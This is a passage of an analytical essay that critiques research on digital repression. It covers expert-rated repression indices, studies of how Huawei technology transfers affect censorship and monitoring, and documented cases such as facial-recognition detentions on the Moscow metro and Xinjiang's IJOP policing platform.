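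Without separate measures of repression and capacity, a rich democracy that could block any website might look repressive, and a poor dictatorship that cuts off the internet might look harmless. Between 2000 and 2017, dictatorships averaged 0.79 for repression and 0.39 for capacity, while democracies averaged −0.51 and −0.11. Frantz and colleagues conclude that dictatorships repress more than their capacity would suggest, and democracies less. Neither index has natural units, so the figures show only that the two groups differ more in repression than in capacity. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, have more digital repression than their capacity would predict, probably because a shutdown takes little skill.

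Both indices rose over this period in dictatorships and in democracies. A newer dataset, *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, similarly separates repression from capacity and covers 2004 to 2024.

The repression index mainly measures censorship and shutdowns, and social media monitoring is one of its six parts. It leaves out arrests for online speech, and the capacity index has no surveillance score. If a government buys facial recognition and uses it to arrest protesters, its score might therefore not change on either index.

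### Do the scores match observed shutdowns?

The six scores in the repression index rise and fall together. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, is 0.94. Frantz and colleagues also rebuilt the index separately for random halves of the data, earlier and later years, and different regions. These versions correlated with the original at more than 0.99.

These tests show that the index is consistent, but not that it is accurate. The scores for blocking websites and for running a state social network are closely related, even though the activities are different. Governments that do one may well do the other, or experts may rate a government badly on everything because they regard it as repressive. Some country scores count against the second explanation. For example, Belarus, a long-standing dictatorship, scores lower for digital repression than Namibia, which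 is hard to explain if experts went by reputation alone.

A better check is to compare the scores with observed events. Frantz and colleagues used two records of internet shutdowns and a political filtering score from the OpenNet Initiative, a censorship research project. The experts' shutdown score correlated at only 0.15 and 0.27 with the shutdown records and at 0.16 with the filtering score.

Frantz and colleagues reply that the records count every local shutdown, including many in Indian-controlled Kashmir, while experts rate the country as a whole and probably think mostly of its main cities. This is plausible, and the records are not a reliable standard either, since they correlate with each other at only 0.24. But if experts and records agree so little about something as visible as a shutdown, there is little reason to trust the experts more on monitoring, which is mostly hidden.

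Access Now's *Shutdown tracker* covers 2016 to 2025, so it would allow a newer comparison. It combines technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts, and Access Now warns that it may miss some shutdowns. *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis* treats the choice between technical data and experts as a trade-off. Technical tests can detect that a website is unreachable from inside a country, but a person still has to judge whether officials blocked it for political reasons.

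No comparable record exists for arrests across all these countries, so researchers cannot check the arrest scores in the same way.

### What experts infer and what they miss

An expert who reads that a government has signed a contract with Huawei may conclude that it now monitors people more. V-Dem's model corrects for differences between individual experts, but it can't remove an error that they all make. If all five experts on a country read the same story and lowered their monitoring rating from 3 to 2, which indicates more monitoring, the model would treat their agreement as strong evidence of a change, even if no cameras had been installed. This is a particular problem for studies that use the ratings to measure the effect of Huawei projects.

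Experts also miss surveillance that nobody has exposed. In October 2019, the *New York Times* reported that the Egyptian government had installed software on dissidents' phones to read their emails and follow their movements. Frantz and colleagues cite reports that this surveillance had led to the arrest of at least 33 opposition figures since 2016. An expert who rated Egypt in 2017 could hardly have taken this into account.

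Digital repression scores may reflect publicity as well as surveillance. A democracy with investigative journalists and published contracts could appear to monitor more than a dictatorship that keeps its purchases secret. Comparing each country with its own past removes lasting differences in openness, but a country's score can still jump when secret surveillance becomes public.

Experts also rate each year in hindsight, which can obscure the order of events. Frantz and colleagues point out that Tunisia's scores for digital repression improved sharply from 2010 to 2011 because protesters overthrew President Ben Ali in January 2011 and experts rated the year as a whole. A researcher looking only at 2011 would see low repression alongside mass protest and might conclude that low repression had allowed the protest. They therefore compare each year's protests with the previous year's score.

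Hindsight can still affect the ratings. The project's first dataset appeared in 2019 and went back to 2000, so experts rated the early years knowing how they had turned out. An expert who knew that a regime had survived a wave of protest might remember it as more controlling than it seemed at the time.

### Digital repression and protest

Frantz and colleagues studied 88 autocratic regimes in 75 countries from 2001 to 2017. They used a dataset of anti-government protests with at least 50 participants, and at least one occurred in 58% of the years studied. They tested whether protest became less likely in a regime after its digital repression increased, controlling for digital capacity, online media use, population, how long the regime had lasted, the time since the last protest and the general rise in protest over the period.

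In their main result, a one-unit increase in digital repression lowers the probability of any protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Change in the probability of protest, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, which allows for curved relationships | −4.8 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary regression with year effects | −13.0 | 2.6 |
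| Regression that also removes lasting differences between regimes | −34.6 | 17.0 |

Frantz and colleagues, like Xu, compare a method that removes lasting differences with one that controls for the previous year's outcome. They suggest that if the true effect lies between the two methods' estimates, it is between 10 and 30 points. Their main estimate falls outside this range.

One unit is also a very large change. Only 18.5% of the variation in the index comes from changes within regimes over time, which implies that a regime's score typically moves by about 0.35 units. A change of that size would lower the probability of protest by less than 2 percentage points under the main method, and by about 12 under the regression that removes lasting differences. Both estimates are negative, but they are too far apart to show whether the effect is trivial or large.

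The direction of the relationship could also be misleading, since protest may prompt repression and then fade by itself, as in the Chinese prefectures. Frantz and colleagues illustrate their argument with Cambodia, where protests followed the disputed election of 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. Protests fell from a peak of 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force, and anger about an election usually declines with time. Controlling for the time since the last protest removes only part of this problem.

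Censorship may also hide protests from the journalists whose reports go into protest datasets.

Even if the effect is causal, it comes mostly from censorship and shutdowns, so it provides little evidence about AI surveillance. Cutting off the internet makes it harder for everyone to organise, whereas facial recognition identifies individuals.

### Torture, killings and the survival of regimes

Frantz and colleagues find that when digital repression increased in a dictatorship, V-Dem's index of torture and political killings tended to worsen too. This held when they controlled for digital capacity and online activity, and when they left out civil wars and years in which a regime collapsed. Changes in digital repression also predicted later changes in violence, but not the reverse. By contrast, Dragu and Lupu's argument about prevention implies that digital repression should replace some violence.

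Experts in the same network rate both digital repression and state violence, so an expert who comes to see a government as more brutal might rate it worse on both. Frantz and colleagues partly address this problem by repeating the test with measures of violence drawn from Amnesty International and US State Department reports. Digital repression was still associated with more violence, although the size of the association varied widely. The violence measures agree poorly about when violence increases. One alternative's correlation with V-Dem's index is 0.31 for levels of violence but only 0.05 for year-to-year changes.

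The remaining weakness is that a crisis, such as a failed coup, could lead a government both to shut down the internet and to torture its opponents. Frantz and colleagues suggest instead that digital tools help governments find dissidents, so that they can use violence more precisely. They can't test this with their data, because the violence index doesn't record whether the police had identified the victims beforehand.

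The evidence that digital repression helps regimes survive is weaker still. Of the autocratic regimes in the sample, 41 collapsed between 2001 and 2017, or nearly 4% a year. Regimes with one unit more digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, but this result was not statistically significant with two more conventional methods. When Frantz and colleagues followed the same regimes over time, increases in digital repression made almost no difference to the risk of collapse. Secure regimes may simply have had more time and money to build censorship systems. Survival also differs from autocratization, since a dictatorship can last for decades without becoming harsher.

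### When surveillance is part of the outcome

An index that includes surveillance cannot show whether surveillance causes repression, because the supposed cause is part of the measured effect. Suppose a government buys software to monitor social media, and its monitoring score worsens by 1.2 units while the other five scores in the repression index stay the same. The index, which averages the six scores, worsens by 0.2. A study of such purchases would find that they increase digital repression, even if officials had not blocked any websites or arrested anyone.

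The same problem can arise less visibly when a study uses the index to explain another outcome. If digital repression predicts less protest, a reader may assume that monitoring contributed, although shutdowns alone could explain the whole association. Frantz and colleagues' headline results don't separate the six components of the index.

Researchers can avoid counting surveillance as both cause and outcome by using purchases or contracts as the cause and a score that excludes surveillance as the outcome. The Digital Society Project's question on arrests best suits the claim that surveillance increases repression of individuals, because it covers what happens to people who speak out. Scores for filtering and shutdowns can serve as a comparison, since cameras should have little effect on either. If all the scores worsened equally after a government bought cameras, a general crackdown or the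 experts' overall impression of the country would be a more likely explanation than the cameras.

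## Do Huawei projects increase digital repression?

Carter and Carter nearly avoid counting surveillance as both cause and outcome. They test whether Huawei projects affect four of V-Dem's expert scores, which rate how much a government filters websites, how often it shuts down the internet, how closely it monitors social media, and how likely it is to arrest people for what they post. They analyse each score separately, and only the monitoring score measures surveillance. Their data on 153 projects from 2000 to 2017 come from the American research lab AidData, which they also used to study who buys from Huawei. They conclude that Huawei's technology increases digital repression in autocracies but has no clear effect in democracies.

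### How the comparison works

A country counts as treated from the year it receives a Huawei transfer above a certain value, and it stays treated because the equipment remains in place. Carter and Carter repeat the analysis for five thresholds between $250,000 and $10 million. Unless another threshold is given, the figures below are for transfers of at least $1 million, which 34 countries received.

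Buyers tend to be poorer and more populous than other countries, so Carter and Carter use a variant of generalized synthetic control called matrix completion. They start with a table of V-Dem scores, with a row for each country and a column for each year, and blank out each buyer's scores from the year of the transfer onwards. They then fit a few patterns to the remaining scores and use them to fill in the blanks. The estimated effect is the gap between a buyer's actual scores and the filled-in ones. Yiqing Xu's original version estimates the patterns only from countries that never bought, while this variant also uses buyers' scores from before the transfer. Carter and Carter control for protests, coups, presidential elections, income and access to electricity.

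They analyze autocracies and democracies separately, so an autocracy with Huawei equipment is compared only with other autocracies. The dividing line is 0.42 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. They expect the two groups to differ because autocrats fear mass protest above all and so have more reason to want tools against it, whereas elected leaders gain more from cheap telephone networks and economic growth. Courts, legislatures and journalists can also stop an elected government from misusing the equipment.

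The method requires data on each buyer from before the transfer, and Carter and Carter set the minimum at five years. V-Dem's digital scores start in 2000, so countries that bought before 2005 are excluded. A count under the placebo plots in Carter and Carter's *Online Appendix* (2024) suggests that only nine treated autocracies remain. If so, one or two countries could change the results considerably.

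### The estimates

Higher scores here mean more repression, because Carter and Carter reverse V-Dem's scale. Standard errors are in brackets. The last column is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, treating the groups as independent. A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance.

| Score | Autocracies | Democracies | Difference ÷ its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
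| Website filtering | +0.399 (0.093) | +0.077 (0.052) | 3.0 |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) | 3.3 |
| Social media monitoring | +0.395 (0.165) | +0.203 (0.135) | 0.9 |
| Arrests for online content | +0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) | 2.0 |

All four estimates for autocracies are statistically significant. Carter and Carter judge their size against the usual gap in filtering between autocracies and democracies. Autocracies average 0.94, about the level of Uganda in 2021, and democracies average −1.28, about the level of Canada or Germany. The gap is 2.22, so an effect of 0.399 means that a typical autocracy that bought from Huawei increased its filtering by about 18% of the gap.

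The paper's text reports effects equal to 20% to 25% of the gap for filtering, shutdowns and monitoring, and about 10% for arrests. Averages for shutdowns, monitoring and arrests are available only for 2000. Using those averages, the effects are about 26% of the gap for shutdowns, 21% for monitoring and 9% for arrests.

The effects take a year or two to appear, as expected if the equipment has to be installed first. Ten years after the transfer, they reach nearly 25% of the gap for filtering and about 35% for shutdowns.

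Only the arrest estimate directly concerns repression of individuals. It is the smallest of the four, and it reflects experts' opinions of how likely an arrest would be, not arrest counts.

### No clear effect in democracies?

In democracies, the estimates for filtering and monitoring are positive at all five transfer-size thresholds. The filtering estimate is significant at the 5% level for transfers of at least $250,000 (0.140) and at the 10% level at three other thresholds. The monitoring estimates range from 0.186 to 0.241, and only the one at the lowest threshold is significant, at the 10% level. The estimates for shutdowns and arrests are negative at every threshold, but none is significant.

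Carter and Carter conclude from these results that there is no "clear or consistent" effect, and put its size at just 3% of the gap between regimes. Their conclusion is reasonable for digital repression overall, since two scores go up and two go down. But the 3% figure matches only the estimate for filtering. The estimate for monitoring, 0.203, is about 11% of the gap in 2000.

The contrast between regimes is also weakest for the monitoring score. The estimate for autocracies is twice the one for democracies, but the difference is smaller than its standard error. The evidence that Huawei's effect depends on political institutions is therefore much stronger for censorship than for surveillance.

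The monitoring result also changes with the definition of an autocracy. Carter and Carter test five alternative definitions and call the results essentially the same, or similar but weaker for the broadest one. For monitoring, however, three of the five reverse the order of the two groups:

| Countries counted as autocracies | Effect on monitoring in autocracies | Effect on monitoring in democracies |
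|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 on V-Dem's index (main analysis) | 0.395 | 0.203 |
| Below 0.33 | 0.210 | 0.394 |
| Below 0.5 | 0.394 | 0.227 |
| Below 0.6 | 0.346 | 0.191 |
| Polity score of 0 or less | 0.168 | 0.368 |
| No contested elections with wide suffrage | 0.255 | 0.438 |

When the cut-off moves from 0.42 to 0.33, a few countries between dictatorship and democracy switch groups, and the large effect appears in whichever group contains them. Monitoring therefore seems to have risen most after Huawei transfers in these intermediate countries. This fits Carrozza and colleagues' expectation that governments already sliding towards autocracy gain most from imported surveillance. But such governments are also the most likely to have increased monitoring without Huawei. The sample sizes in the tables can't be used to check this, because they are the same 1,322 country-years for autocracies under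 four different cut-offs, which cannot be right.

Few of the democracies that bought the most from Huawei are firmly established. According to *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary by Stanford University's research centre CDDRL, Freedom House rates only one of the 20 largest recipients, Costa Rica, as "free".

### Do courts and a free press prevent misuse?

Opposite effects in strong and weak democracies can produce an average near zero. Carter and Carter therefore test whether Huawei's effect within democracies depends on five possible "guardrails": freedom of association, the rule of law, the legislature's power over the executive, fair elections and the treatment of journalists. They use difference-in-differences here because generalized synthetic control cannot estimate these interactions.

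For the rule of law, which V-Dem scores from 0 to 1, the estimated effect of Huawei transfers on social media monitoring is

effect = 1.426 − 1.780 × rule of law

Monitoring would rise by 0.54 in a democracy that scores 0.5, more than in the average autocracy. At 0.8 the effect is zero, and at 0.95 it is −0.27. Freedom of association and the treatment of journalists show a similar pattern for monitoring, filtering and shutdowns. Fair elections make no significant difference to monitoring. Carter and Carter conclude that civil society, courts and independent media offer the most protection. They also conclude that governments with weak guardrails are more likely to monitor social media and shut down the internet than to filter websites or arrest people.

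Carter and Carter rightly present this as a lead for further research, because their measures of the guardrails overlap with their measures of repression. V-Dem's rule-of-law index includes freedom of movement and freedom from physical abuse, and its question about journalists covers arrests by the authorities. A government that starts jailing critics will therefore score worse on the guardrail and on the outcome in the same year, with or without Huawei. They also test each guardrail separately, and countries with good courts usually have a free press too, so the estimates can't show which guardrail matters.

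Carter and Carter's main example is Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient. In 2018 President Carlos Alvarado quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other government bodies. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned and Alvarado closed the unit. Institutions stopped a misuse of data in this case, but Carter and Carter do not say that the unit used Huawei equipment.

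### Checks against other explanations

Experts who notice a large Chinese presence in a country may assume that repression has increased. Carter and Carter test this by replacing Huawei transfers with other Chinese support: development aid, weapons and other official finance. They report "no evidence" of an effect, but five of the 24 estimates in their appendix are positive and significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. In autocracies, large amounts of Chinese official finance are associated with 0.309 more monitoring and a 0.186 higher arrest score, compared with 0.395 and 0.207 for Huawei. In democracies, Chinese weapons are associated with 0.403 more monitoring, twice the Huawei estimate.

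These results could mean that experts react to China's presence, or that governments that grow closer to Beijing become more repressive regardless of what they buy. Part of the overlap may also be mechanical, because Huawei projects come from the same database as the other finance. The check can't detect whether experts infer more monitoring from news of a Huawei contract, since nobody would infer that from a Chinese-built dam.

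Huawei equipment may also increase repression only because it brings more people online, which gives governments more to censor. Carter and Carter find no increase in repression in autocracies with above-median internet use (four estimates from −0.10 to +0.07, with standard errors of 0.10 to 0.14). This is fairly good evidence that internet growth alone does not explain the results. Their broadband estimates are too imprecise to help. They claim that Huawei is distinctive, but neither test shows this because neither compares Huawei's networks with similar ones from Ericsson or Nokia.

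The results for Freedom House's internet freedom index are mixed. In autocracies, Huawei transfers lower the total score by 3.2 points out of 100 (standard error 1.4). The drop comes from users' rights and internet access. The score for limits on content does not worsen, which is surprising because filtering is among the clearest results in the main analysis. In democracies, the total score improves by 1.8 points for transfers of at least $1 million but worsens by 3.2 points when the threshold is $250,000.

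These estimates are based on just over 300 country-years. For democracies, the $1 million model uses only one year before the transfer, which is too little data to estimate a trend or how strongly a country reacts to shocks abroad.

The placebo test checks whether the method finds an effect before the transfer, when there cannot be one. It leaves out some of the years just before each transfer and predicts the outcomes for those years. If the buyers were already on a different path, the predictions would be off. The average errors are not significantly different from zero, with p-values from 0.43 to 0.95.

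However, a placebo test with few countries will often miss a real difference. In *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators* (2021), Liu, Wang and Xu, who developed the test, therefore recommend a second version when data are limited. It assumes that the difference before the transfer is large and checks whether the data can reject this, so a low p-value is reassuring. Carter and Carter's p-values on this version are between 0.16 and 0.33. Their appendix treats all the high p-values as reassuring, but on the second version a high p-value means that the data can't rule out a sizeable difference before the transfer. Liu and colleagues count a p-value of 0.13 as a failure in one of their examples.

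Monitoring is again the least stable score in the remaining checks, which vary the method. With staggered difference-in-differences, the effects in autocracies shrink to 0.262 for filtering, 0.283 for shutdowns and 0.133 for arrests, all still significant, but the effect on monitoring falls to 0.041 (standard error 0.064) and is not significant. Requiring at least six years of data before the transfer instead of five cuts the monitoring estimate from 0.395 to 0.174, while filtering and shutdowns change much less. In an ordinary regression on the value of transfers, only the effect on shutdowns is significant at the 5% level.

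### Governments that buy before a crackdown

Carter and Carter chose generalized synthetic control because it does not require parallel trends. It still requires what Liu and colleagues call strict exogeneity, which fails if governments buy equipment in response to past repression or in preparation for a crackdown.

Suppose a president decides in 2013 to silence critics before an election in 2016. The government signs a Huawei contract in 2014, passes a harsh internet law in 2015 and starts arresting bloggers. The country's repression score is flat until 2014 and then rises by 0.4. The method forecasts that the score would have stayed flat without Huawei, so it attributes the whole rise to Huawei, although the law and the arrests might have raised the score by 0.3 anyway. The placebo test would not detect this error, because the president's plan did not affect the earlier scores.

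Real buyers resemble this president. According to War on the Rocks (2020), both Uganda and Serbia had strong political reasons to use digital tools against opponents when they bought Huawei's facial recognition cameras. Uganda had begun tightening control well before its president received Huawei's first Safe City platform in 2015. Its parliament passed a law in 2010 that let the government monitor private communications, and another in 2011 that made it easier to prosecute online speech.

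In a December 2022 working paper on Africa, Carter and Carter test whether repression in one year predicts Huawei transfers in the next. They find that it does not in autocracies, where the estimates are close to zero. This is useful evidence that governments are not buying in response to past repression, but the test cannot detect whether they buy because they plan to repress later. The controls for protests, coups and elections help only with visible crises.

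### Secret contracts and the lower bound

Huawei's contracts often forbid governments from disclosing them. The contract for Mauritius's Safe City required the police to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked questions. AidData must therefore have missed some transfers, so Carter and Carter argue that their estimates are lower bounds.

Suppose Huawei equipment raises a score by 0.4, and 6 of the 30 countries in the comparison group secretly have it. Those six countries raise the comparison group's average by 0.08, so the estimate is 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32, which is too low.

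But this holds only if the missing contracts are similar to the recorded ones. Contracts may be more likely to become public when police use the equipment against opponents, because journalists then investigate where it came from. Suppose ten autocracies buy the equipment. Repression rises by 0.4 in the five that get it working and not at all in the other five, so the average effect is 0.2. If only the first five contracts become public, the study counts the other five countries as non-buyers and estimates an effect of 0.4, twice the true average.

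Missing contracts also offset only part of any upward bias. If purchases timed to crackdowns inflate the estimate by 0.2 and missing contracts reduce it by 0.08, the estimate is still 0.12 too high. The estimates would be lower bounds only if missing contracts were the study's main problem, and the timing of purchases is probably a bigger one.

### Telephone networks more than cameras

Most of the projects' value is in communications, and nearly all the rest is in energy. The largest transfer is a $300 million credit to Indonesia's state telephone company. Other projects train officials or university students. Carter and Carter don't know what each contract contained, so they use the contract's value as a rough guide. They acknowledge that a Safe City is more likely to help repression than a course for students.

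The effects on filtering and shutdowns are larger and more stable than the effect on arrests, possibly because Huawei's networks generally include devices that inspect internet traffic and can block websites. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries and evidence of their use for censorship in at least 18. A study of cameras could use filtering and shutdowns as comparison outcomes because cameras should not affect them, but a study of Huawei's network equipment cannot.

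The study therefore covers digital infrastructure from one company and can't isolate the effect of AI surveillance. The project data also end in 2017, two years before Uganda ordered its facial recognition system. Huawei listed 40 countries with its smart city technology in 2017, and the number passed 100 soon afterwards. Carter and Carter quote V-Dem scores from as late as 2021, so the comparison group may include some countries that first bought from Huawei after 2017, which would make the estimates too small.

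### The earlier study of Africa

The 2025 article grew out of the Africa working paper, so the two aren't independent. The working paper covers 84 projects in 32 African countries, worth nearly $400 million. With the same method and threshold, its estimates for autocracies are all smaller:

| Score | Africa (2022) | World (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Website filtering | 0.307 (0.131) | 0.399 (0.093) |
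| Internet shutdowns | 0.197 (0.107) | 0.433 (0.102) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.163 (0.114) | 0.395 (0.165) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.143 (0.067) | 0.207 (0.077) |

In Africa, the effect on monitoring is not significant, and the effect on shutdowns is significant only at the 10% level. The working paper requires eight years of data before each transfer. When Carter and Carter apply the same rule to the whole world, the monitoring estimate falls to 0.168, close to the African estimate. The shutdown estimate stays at 0.432, so for shutdowns, the difference between the African and global results does come from the countries studied.

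The African estimates grow with the size of the transfer. At $10 million or more, filtering rises by 0.574 and monitoring by 0.384, and all four effects are significant. Larger contracts may do more, but governments that sign them may also be more determined to control the internet. The estimates also rest on very few countries. Only nine African autocracies received at least $1 million, and seven received at least $10 million. Only three African democracies received at least $5 million. For these three, the difference-in-differences estimate is an increase in shutdowns of 0.468, larger than any estimate from the same method for African autocracies. Carter and Carter rightly do not treat this as a consistent result, given the number of countries.

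In the working paper, but not the global article, Carter and Carter control for other Chinese aid, finance and weapons in the same model as the Huawei transfers. The effect on filtering falls only from 0.307 to 0.282, and the effect on monitoring from 0.163 to 0.140. Controlling for them together addresses the concern about Chinese influence in general better than testing each kind of support separately.

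They also find no effect on large-scale violence, such as political killings or attacks on protesters, in Africa's autocracies. This is consistent with the theory that governments need less indiscriminate force when they can target individuals, but several of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase or a decrease.

### Does the equipment reduce protest abroad?

Digital repression may increase without reducing protest. In the global data, Carter and Carter estimate that Huawei transfers reduce the yearly number of protests in autocracies by 0.9, with a standard error of 1.0. They ran this test to check that new networks had not provoked protests, and it gives no good evidence that the equipment prevented any. They leave the effects on coups and regime collapse to future research.

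*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, tests the effect on protest with different data, combining trade statistics, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's records and news-based counts of unrest. It finds only limited evidence that Chinese surveillance products reduce unrest and suggests that protest may rise in the short term. The abstract gives no estimates. A short-term rise could reflect reverse causality, since Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies import more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest.

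The thesis also argues that buyers' motives are mostly benign and that China uses the exports to build closer relations, not to spread its political model. This would not contradict Carter and Carter's main result, because a government may buy cameras or a telephone network for ordinary reasons and later use them against its critics.

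## Arrests that can be traced to the technology

None of the studies so far records how the police found a particular person. Some individual cases do show this, because a court file or leaked police list records what the software did before officers acted.

In a single case, the test is whether the police would have stopped this person without the system, which lawyers call but-for causation. This is the same Y(0) as in the two-town example, but with one person there is no second town to compare. We have to work out whether what the police already knew, phone records, informants or ordinary detective work would have led them to the same person. Suppose police have a photograph of a marcher, and software names her within an hour. If an officer who had arrested her before would have recognised her the next morning, the software only brought the arrest forward by a day. If nobody at the station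 had ever seen her, the software probably caused the arrest.

Facial recognition can identify a stranger or locate a known person. Even when police use it for both in the same arrest, the claim that they could not have succeeded without it may be strong for one use and weak for the other.

### A cardboard figure on the Moscow metro

*Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023) describes the arrest of Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the Moscow metro on 23 August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The next day the metro's anti-extremism police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, and by 26 August they had his name and home address. By Glukhin's account, officers went to his home at about 10 a.m. on 30 August while he was out, and police arrested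 him at a metro station an hour later. He says they told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for demonstrating without prior notice.

The police reports do not mention facial recognition and attribute the identification to "operational-search activities" without further explanation. The Court inferred that police had used facial recognition because they had Glukhin's name within two days, though nothing in the pictures showed it. When asked directly, the Russian government neither denied using the software nor offered another explanation. Russian law did not require police to record its use, so Glukhin could hardly have proved it himself.

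A court can reasonably hold a government's silence against it, but silence is weaker evidence of cause than a log of the search would be. Even so, the claim that police would not have identified him without the technology is fairly strong. They recorded his name on 26 August and did not watch the station's security footage until the next day, so the name did not come from that footage. An informant or a search of social networks might have produced it. But the offence carried a small fine, and the police might not have bothered without an easy way to put a name to a face.

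The claim that the technology led police to the place where they arrested Glukhin is weak. They knew where he lived and could have gone back that evening. The government also told the Court that he was not on any wanted list, and a live camera can flag only faces in its database. Either the police kept a list that the government did not count as a wanted list, or they found him some other way.

In July 2023 the Court ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. The ruling did not stop the practice. Russia had stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and it refuses to carry out the Court's rulings even on events before then, according to *The stalker state* (2023), an article by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests.

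### Detained on the way to the theatre

By 2022 Moscow police were using the metro cameras against people who had not yet protested. When the software flags a passenger, an operator of the Sfera system alerts officers at the station. OVD-Info counted at least 141 such preventive detentions in 2022, according to Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*. Most fell on three days when the authorities expected protests, with 37 on Victory Day in May, 43 on Russia Day in June and 41 on Flag Day in August, according to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*. Another nine came on 22 September, the day after President Putin announced a partial mobilisation for the war in Ukraine.

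The evidence in these cases is better than in Glukhin's because police officers themselves described the alerts. In court extracts that OVD-Info published, one officer said that Sfera's operator alerted him at about 19:44 on 30 September 2022 to a passenger who resembled a listed man. Police stopped the man on the platform at 19:46. He had been under surveillance since 16:59 on 21 September, the day Russia announced mobilisation. In another extract, officers received a text message that a woman listed for taking part in a rally had entered a station, and they asked her to leave the train.

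Police had chosen these people beforehand, usually because of earlier protests. Human Rights Watch (2022) describes a woman who said the system had matched her face with a photograph police took when they detained her at an anti-war protest. The software therefore alerted police when a known opponent walked through a ticket gate, but added little else to what they knew.

There is a strong case that police would not have made the metro stops without facial recognition. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations, and all but one understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. One was going to the theatre with his wife and children, and another was taking her mother to a doctor. Without an alert, an officer in the station would have had no reason to pick them out of the crowd. Police could have visited them at home instead, but that takes officers'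 time, and many people are out on a public holiday.

Police used both methods on Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee. In May 2022 he held up an anti-war poster in central Moscow. A little over a week later, police stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest, released him and detained him again as he travelled home. They detained him in the metro again in June, August and September, and went to his home twice to warn him against protesting. He would clearly have faced some repression without the cameras, though probably less often. RFE/RL reported that the activist Arina Yaroslavtseva said police detained her twice on Russia Day, in different districts. An automatic alert would produce repeated stops like these if nobody removed the person's name from the list after the first one.

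Arrest statistics based on charges would miss nearly all of this. Police held the 29 people for 10 minutes to 18 hours and charged none of them. At least 12 signed a document promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning. The stops did not always deter people, since Chernyshov handed out badges reading "No to War" in June.

The totals are less certain than the individual cases. The day after Flag Day, The Moscow Times (2022) reported OVD-Info's count of 33 detentions in the metro and wrote that facial recognition had flagged some of those detained. The later figure is 41, with every detention attributed to facial recognition. More people may have come forward, but the later count may also include people whom officers recognised by sight.

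By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits with OVD-Info's help, and in every case OVD-Info knew of, the Russian court of first instance refused to find the detention illegal. More recently, police have reportedly used the cameras on people who are not protesters. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) reports a rights group's account of a 19-year-old who was contesting his call-up. Police detained him in the metro and took him to a conscription centre, where they were reportedly holding about 20 others in the same position. The enlistment office presumably had his address, so the cameras may only have spared police a trip to his home, unless he was avoiding it. It is also unclear whether this is repression in the sense of stopping political opposition, though the men were resisting military service in wartime.

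### Protesters whom police found without the software

Russian police were already tracing and detaining people after protests before facial recognition was widespread. In a 2022 report that the European Court quotes, OVD-Info counted 219 such detentions in 39 regions in 2018, usually one or two per event. Moscow had only started to install facial recognition in its metro that spring, so the figure is a rough guide to what police could do by other means. The practice became widespread in 2020, which OVD-Info attributes partly to facial recognition and partly to better monitoring of social networks.

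Court records also make it hard to tell whether facial recognition software or ordinary cameras led to an arrest. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow cases and identified hundreds of protesters whom police had arrested with substantial help from cameras. The surveillance evidence usually came from the city's own cameras, and only "several" cases directly mention a facial recognition algorithm, according to Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*. OVD-Info found that police avoid recording their use of the software, so the true number is probably higher. But officers can also recognise people by watching the footage themselves, and those arrests don't involve AI surveillance.

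Police sometimes need little technology, as a case from August 2026 shows. Mediazona's *Supreme Court, arrest, emigration* (2026) describes what happened to Daria Bunkova and Nabi Balabekov, a married couple in their early twenties. On 10 August they handed out leaflets outside Russia's Supreme Court, which was about to strike the anti-war party Yabloko from the September ballot. Riot police photographed people's passports, and an anti-extremism officer took several pictures of the couple. A week later, officers detained Bunkova in the stairwell of her building and Balabekov at the police station where he had gone to ask about her. Balabekov says they beat him until he unlocked his phone. The couple fled Russia in early September.

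Their account does not mention facial recognition. Officers may have run the photographs through it, but police had detained both of them at earlier protests and would have had their details on file. The software could have saved an hour or two of searching records, but it would be hard to argue that it caused the arrests.

### Who decided on detention in Xinjiang

Of these cases, Xinjiang, in north-western China, is the one where the most people lost their freedom and where the software's effect is hardest to determine. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data about residents and flags people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* examined the phone app that connects officers to the platform. A security company reverse-engineered the November 2017 version to identify the tasks it assigned to officers.

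The platform collects data from checkpoints, from devices that detect phones and from cameras, some with facial recognition. It flags people who use a phone registered to someone else, use more electricity than "normal" or leave their home district without permission. It sends an officer an "investigative mission" to question the person, check the phone for any of 51 suspicious tools such as WhatsApp, and report whether the person seems suspicious. Officials evaluate people on the resulting lists for detention. Most of the rules appear to be simple conditions, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch could not see the central system, which may use more complex software.

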